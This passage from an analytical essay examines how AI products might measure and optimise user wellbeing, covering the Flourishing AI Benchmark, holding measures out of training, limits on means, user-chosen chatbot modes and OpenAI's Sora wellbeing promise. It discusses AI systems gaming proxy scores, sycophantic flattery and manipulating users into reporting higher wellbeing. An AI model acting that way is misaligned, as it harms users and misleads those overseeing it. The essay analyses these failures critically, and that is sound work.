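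Design B, in which people feel wonderful but see much less of their friends, has the highest ordinary average. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, penalises uneven results, so it ranks design C first. It still ranks B above having no app, whereas using the minimum score rules B out. According to Ruan and colleagues, the Flourishing AI Benchmark uses a geometric mean for this reason. Hilliard and colleagues used the benchmark to score 28 models across seven dimensions. It scores the models' answers, so it doesn't measure how their users' lives go.

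A minimum threshold doesn't prevent losses above it. Someone who scores 8 for relationships could lose three points before a threshold of 5 protected her, so it would be safer to limit how far anyone's score can fall from where it started. The thresholds also depend on good measures. Because surveys are slow and expensive, Ruan and colleagues want to add data that organisations can follow in real time, such as healthcare use and sickness absence. They acknowledge that some of these figures are ambiguous, and managers could easily distort them. Absence, for example, falls when workers are healthier, but also when they are afraid to call in sick.

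The choice of dimensions is also disputable. A hedonist would say that most of them matter only through their effects on how people feel. Planetary wellbeing raises a different problem, because a healthy forest may be good for many people, or good in itself, without being part of how well any one person's life is going. There are good reasons to stop an AI system from destroying forests, but including forests in a wellbeing score makes the score harder to interpret.

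Ruan and colleagues also disagree with themselves, or nearly so, about what the score is for. They describe it as a decision aid and "not as a ready-made universal reward function", since nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the scheme in a field trial. But they also propose that AI systems should optimise

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement or output and *F* is flourishing, with more and more weight on *F* as AI makes goods abundant. A weighted sum of this kind lets a large enough profit outweigh a loss of flourishing, and a large enough gain in one dimension outweigh a loss in another, unless the thresholds also apply. Their decision rules for human managers look considerably safer than their formula for machines.

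Ruan and colleagues see their work as close to "positive alignment", which Laukkonen and colleagues proposed in 2026. Ruan and colleagues describe it as going beyond preventing harm to designing and evaluating AI systems for how well they support human and ecological flourishing. It aims to allow for different values, fit the context and let users direct the system. The addition is reasonable, because a chatbot could avoid every recognised harm and still waste people's time. But a developer who wants to train for flourishing still has to choose a measure of it, and then faces the same difficulties.

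### Keeping a measure out of training

One way to protect a measure of wellbeing is to avoid training on it. A company could train its chatbot on user ratings and separately ask a random sample of users, three months later, how their lives were going. If the ratings rose and the later answers didn't improve, the company would have reason to suspect that the chatbot had learned to please users without making their lives better. Students' performance in later courses gave the Air Force Academy a similar check on its calculus professors.

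Anderson and colleagues want companies to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update and publish how readily each version agrees or disagrees with users. Such checks might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release.

The protection weakens if the company uses the separate measure to choose between many versions, because this optimises the measure even if it is never used in training. Suppose the company tests twenty versions that are all equally good for people, and chance typically moves each result by 0.1 points. The best result will be about 0.19 points above the average through luck alone. Testing the winner again on new users would expose that mistake. But if the winner scored well because it made people feel guilty about giving low answers, it would score well again in the second test.

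An outside body could run the survey and reveal the results only after a release. It would still need access to the company's users, and the company would need some reason to act on poor results.

### Forbidding some of the means

Developers could keep the same measure but restrict how a system may raise it. They could bar the happiness app from rewording its question, delaying the question until after good news, or telling users anything false. Anderson and colleagues similarly want training to set explicit limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging users to escalate a situation, rather than rely on a general reward for helpfulness to prevent them.

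In the example with ten units of effort, suppose a rule limits *y*, the effort spent on pleasing the user, to one unit. The other nine go into improving her life, so her real gain rises from 1.41 to 3, close to the maximum. This is a larger improvement than asking later produces, and it doesn't require waiting a month.

But the rule has to cover every way of pleasing her. If the app finds an equally effective way that the rule doesn't cover, it will spend 7.2 units on that, and her real gain will be only 1.34. Bostrom's programmers left a similar gap when they banned interference with facial muscles but not with the brain. Rules work best against acts that are easy to recognise, such as moving the slider to 8. They are less reliable against persuasion, because the same sentence may be honest encouragement for one person and flattery for another.

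Developers can also adopt limits on means without deciding which theory of wellbeing is correct. A hedonist and an objective list theorist may disagree about whether a happy illusion is good for someone, but they can agree that an app shouldn't lie to its users. The hedonist might accept this rule only because systems that lie are likely to cause unhappiness eventually, but the developer only needs them to agree on the rule.

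### Whose idea of a good life?

All these proposals require someone to decide what counts as doing well. A user who asks for comfort and gets a lecture could reasonably complain that she never asked the chatbot to improve her. This paternalism objection applies equally to hedonists, since a system that kept her cheerful against her wishes would also override her.

Anderson and colleagues reply by giving users a choice of roles. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges her. When the coach disagrees, it must briefly explain why, referring to her stated goals or to evidence, and she can overrule it or switch modes. It could also watch for patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. It might first slow the conversation and mention the pattern, and suggest outside help only if things got worse.

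Letting users choose how the AI treats them answers much of the objection. We don't usually call a running coach paternalistic for making us run, because we hired him and can fire him. The researchers concede that choice doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels can steer people, and they want those audited too. They also doubt that a menu is enough without different training. If a model has been rewarded for agreeing with users, a "coach" setting has to counteract that training.

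The people who most need a coach may not choose one. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of those who tried three kinds of chatbot chose the sycophantic one. A company can respect that choice and leave them with flattery, or override it and be paternalistic. It may be able to compromise by letting people choose a mode when they are calm, with an honest description of what each does, and having the chatbot ask before it leaves that mode when they are upset. But this gives the choices people make when calm authority over the ones they make when upset, and the calm choice isn't always right.

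Companies already make such decisions. OpenAI says that when someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through rather than give an answer. That may well be wise, but it is a judgement about what is good for her, and she did ask for an answer. In *Sora 2*, his post announcing the company's video app, Sora, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave more weight to what users want. He wrote that if they "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry", the app would help them do it.

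### What happened to Sora's promise

Sora, a social app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, was the most explicit attempt so far by a large AI company to tie a product to its users' own view of their lives. OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025 and said in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it would keep user wellbeing as its "main goal" and was not optimising for time spent in the feed. The company promised to poll users periodically on their wellbeing and give them the option of adjusting their feed by describing in ordinary language what they wanted to see.

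One way to use polls in a feed is to ask a small sample of users to rate videos, train a model to predict everyone else's ratings, and rank videos partly by the prediction. Suppose a video's score is the number of seconds a user is likely to watch plus *w* times the user's likely rating out of 5. A video predicted to get 50 seconds of viewing and a rating of 2 scores 50 + 2*w*, and one predicted to get 20 seconds and a rating of 4 scores 20 + 4*w*. The better-rated video ranks higher only if *w* is above 15, so in choosing *w* the company decides how many seconds of viewing it would give up for one more rating point.

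OpenAI said only that its polls would lead to an offer to adjust the feed, not that they would affect the ranking in this way. Polls about single videos would also miss much of the problem. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026), Altman made himself use TikTok to learn about it while OpenAI was building Sora. His use grew from ten minutes before bed to three hours on a Saturday afternoon, which he said he was "really enjoying" at the time. He would presumably have rated most of the videos highly, but he still deleted the app.

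Altman's longer-term test for Sora was whether most users, looking back over the past six months, felt that using it had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would close the service. This is an unusually demanding promise, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* noted that Sora still relied on the short videos, personalisation and quick feedback that critics blame for addictive behaviour elsewhere.

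The test has weaknesses even if everyone answers honestly. Users can't know how the six months would have gone without the app. The app could pass if a majority were slightly better off while the rest lost an hour's sleep every night. The test also leaves out people who quit. Suppose 1,000 people join, 600 give up because the app wastes their time, and 300 of the remaining 400 say it has improved their lives. The app passes with 75%, although only 30% of those who joined said they had benefited. OpenAI was admitting people by invitation, so it could have chosen at random which groups of friends to invite first, then compared them with the groups still waiting. That would have been much better evidence than asking users to imagine their lives without Sora.

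OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (3 February 2026) lists creativity as the first principle for the feed. It doesn't mention wellbeing polls, and the signals it lists for personalising the feed include views, likes, comments and remixes. OpenAI had already said in the launch announcement that the app would maximise creation over consumption, so the document doesn't show a switch from wellbeing to creativity. The omission of the polls also doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped them.

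How much users create is itself a proxy for wellbeing. *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports that nearly all users made something on their first day and 70% did so when they returned. These figures don't show that making videos improved users' lives. Making videos with friends is probably better for people than scrolling alone, but someone can stay up too late making videos as easily as watching them.

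OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and was short of computing power, much of which Sora was using. Downloads had also fallen by 45% by January. Altman later gave the same main reason in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, saying that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing and product capacity on its next generation of systems. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

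The Next Web claims in its headline that OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason that Altman deleted TikTok, but its article attributes the closure to computing costs. None of these accounts says that Sora failed Altman's test. OpenAI announced the closure six days before the first public users could have reached six months on the app, so nobody outside the company could yet have fully answered his question. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results from its wellbeing polls. Sora therefore provides little evidence about whether such a test can work, but it does show that a company can make such a promise and then close the product for other reasons before anyone learns the answer.

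Before computing power ran short, OpenAI had considered putting Sora into ChatGPT, a plan it has since dropped. Altman says in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026) that this would have created incentives leading to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". He was talking about the merger, not the closure, but he evidently thought that competition could push OpenAI towards choices it disliked, whatever its stated principles.

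### Would it be better not to measure wellbeing?

People who distrust happiness targets could conclude from this that companies shouldn't try to measure or optimise wellbeing at all. More measures give a system more things to distort. They also give a company a detailed record of when each user is lonely or anxious, which would be valuable to anyone trying to sell that user something. Defenders of measurement reply that a company that doesn't measure wellbeing will still measure and optimise engagement and revenue.

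The example with ten units of effort suggests that each side is right about some measures. The table shows the user's real gain when the app maximises different scores. The figures for smiles assume that the app estimates happiness from a phone's camera, and that effort spent pleasing her makes her smile four times as much as the same effort spent improving her life.

| What the app maximises | Real gain, out of a possible 3.16 |
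|---|---|
| Watch time | 0.77 |
| Average of the evening score and smiles | 1.00 |
| Evening score | 1.41 |
| Average of the evening score and the later report | 1.98 |
| Later report | 2.83 |

Adding smiles to the evening score makes things worse, because it gives the app another easy way to raise the total without helping, while adding the later report makes things better. The value of each measure therefore depends on how hard it is to raise without helping anyone, and a long list of measures may be worse than a short one. Even the worst wellbeing score in the table beats watch time, but that result depends on the invented numbers. If pleasing her raised smiles ten times as effectively, the average of the evening score and smiles would give a real gain of only 0.52.

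The sceptics' case is strongest against systems that maximise wellbeing scores directly, and much weaker against using the scores to find out how a product has affected its users. Without such scores, nobody would know that people liked flattering chatbots that did them no measurable good. A company can survey a few thousand randomly chosen users about their lives, let someone else analyse the answers, and avoid training its systems on them. It would learn less about each user than if it tracked everyone in real time, and its products would improve more slowly, but its systems would have far fewer chances to learn how to get users to report high wellbeing.
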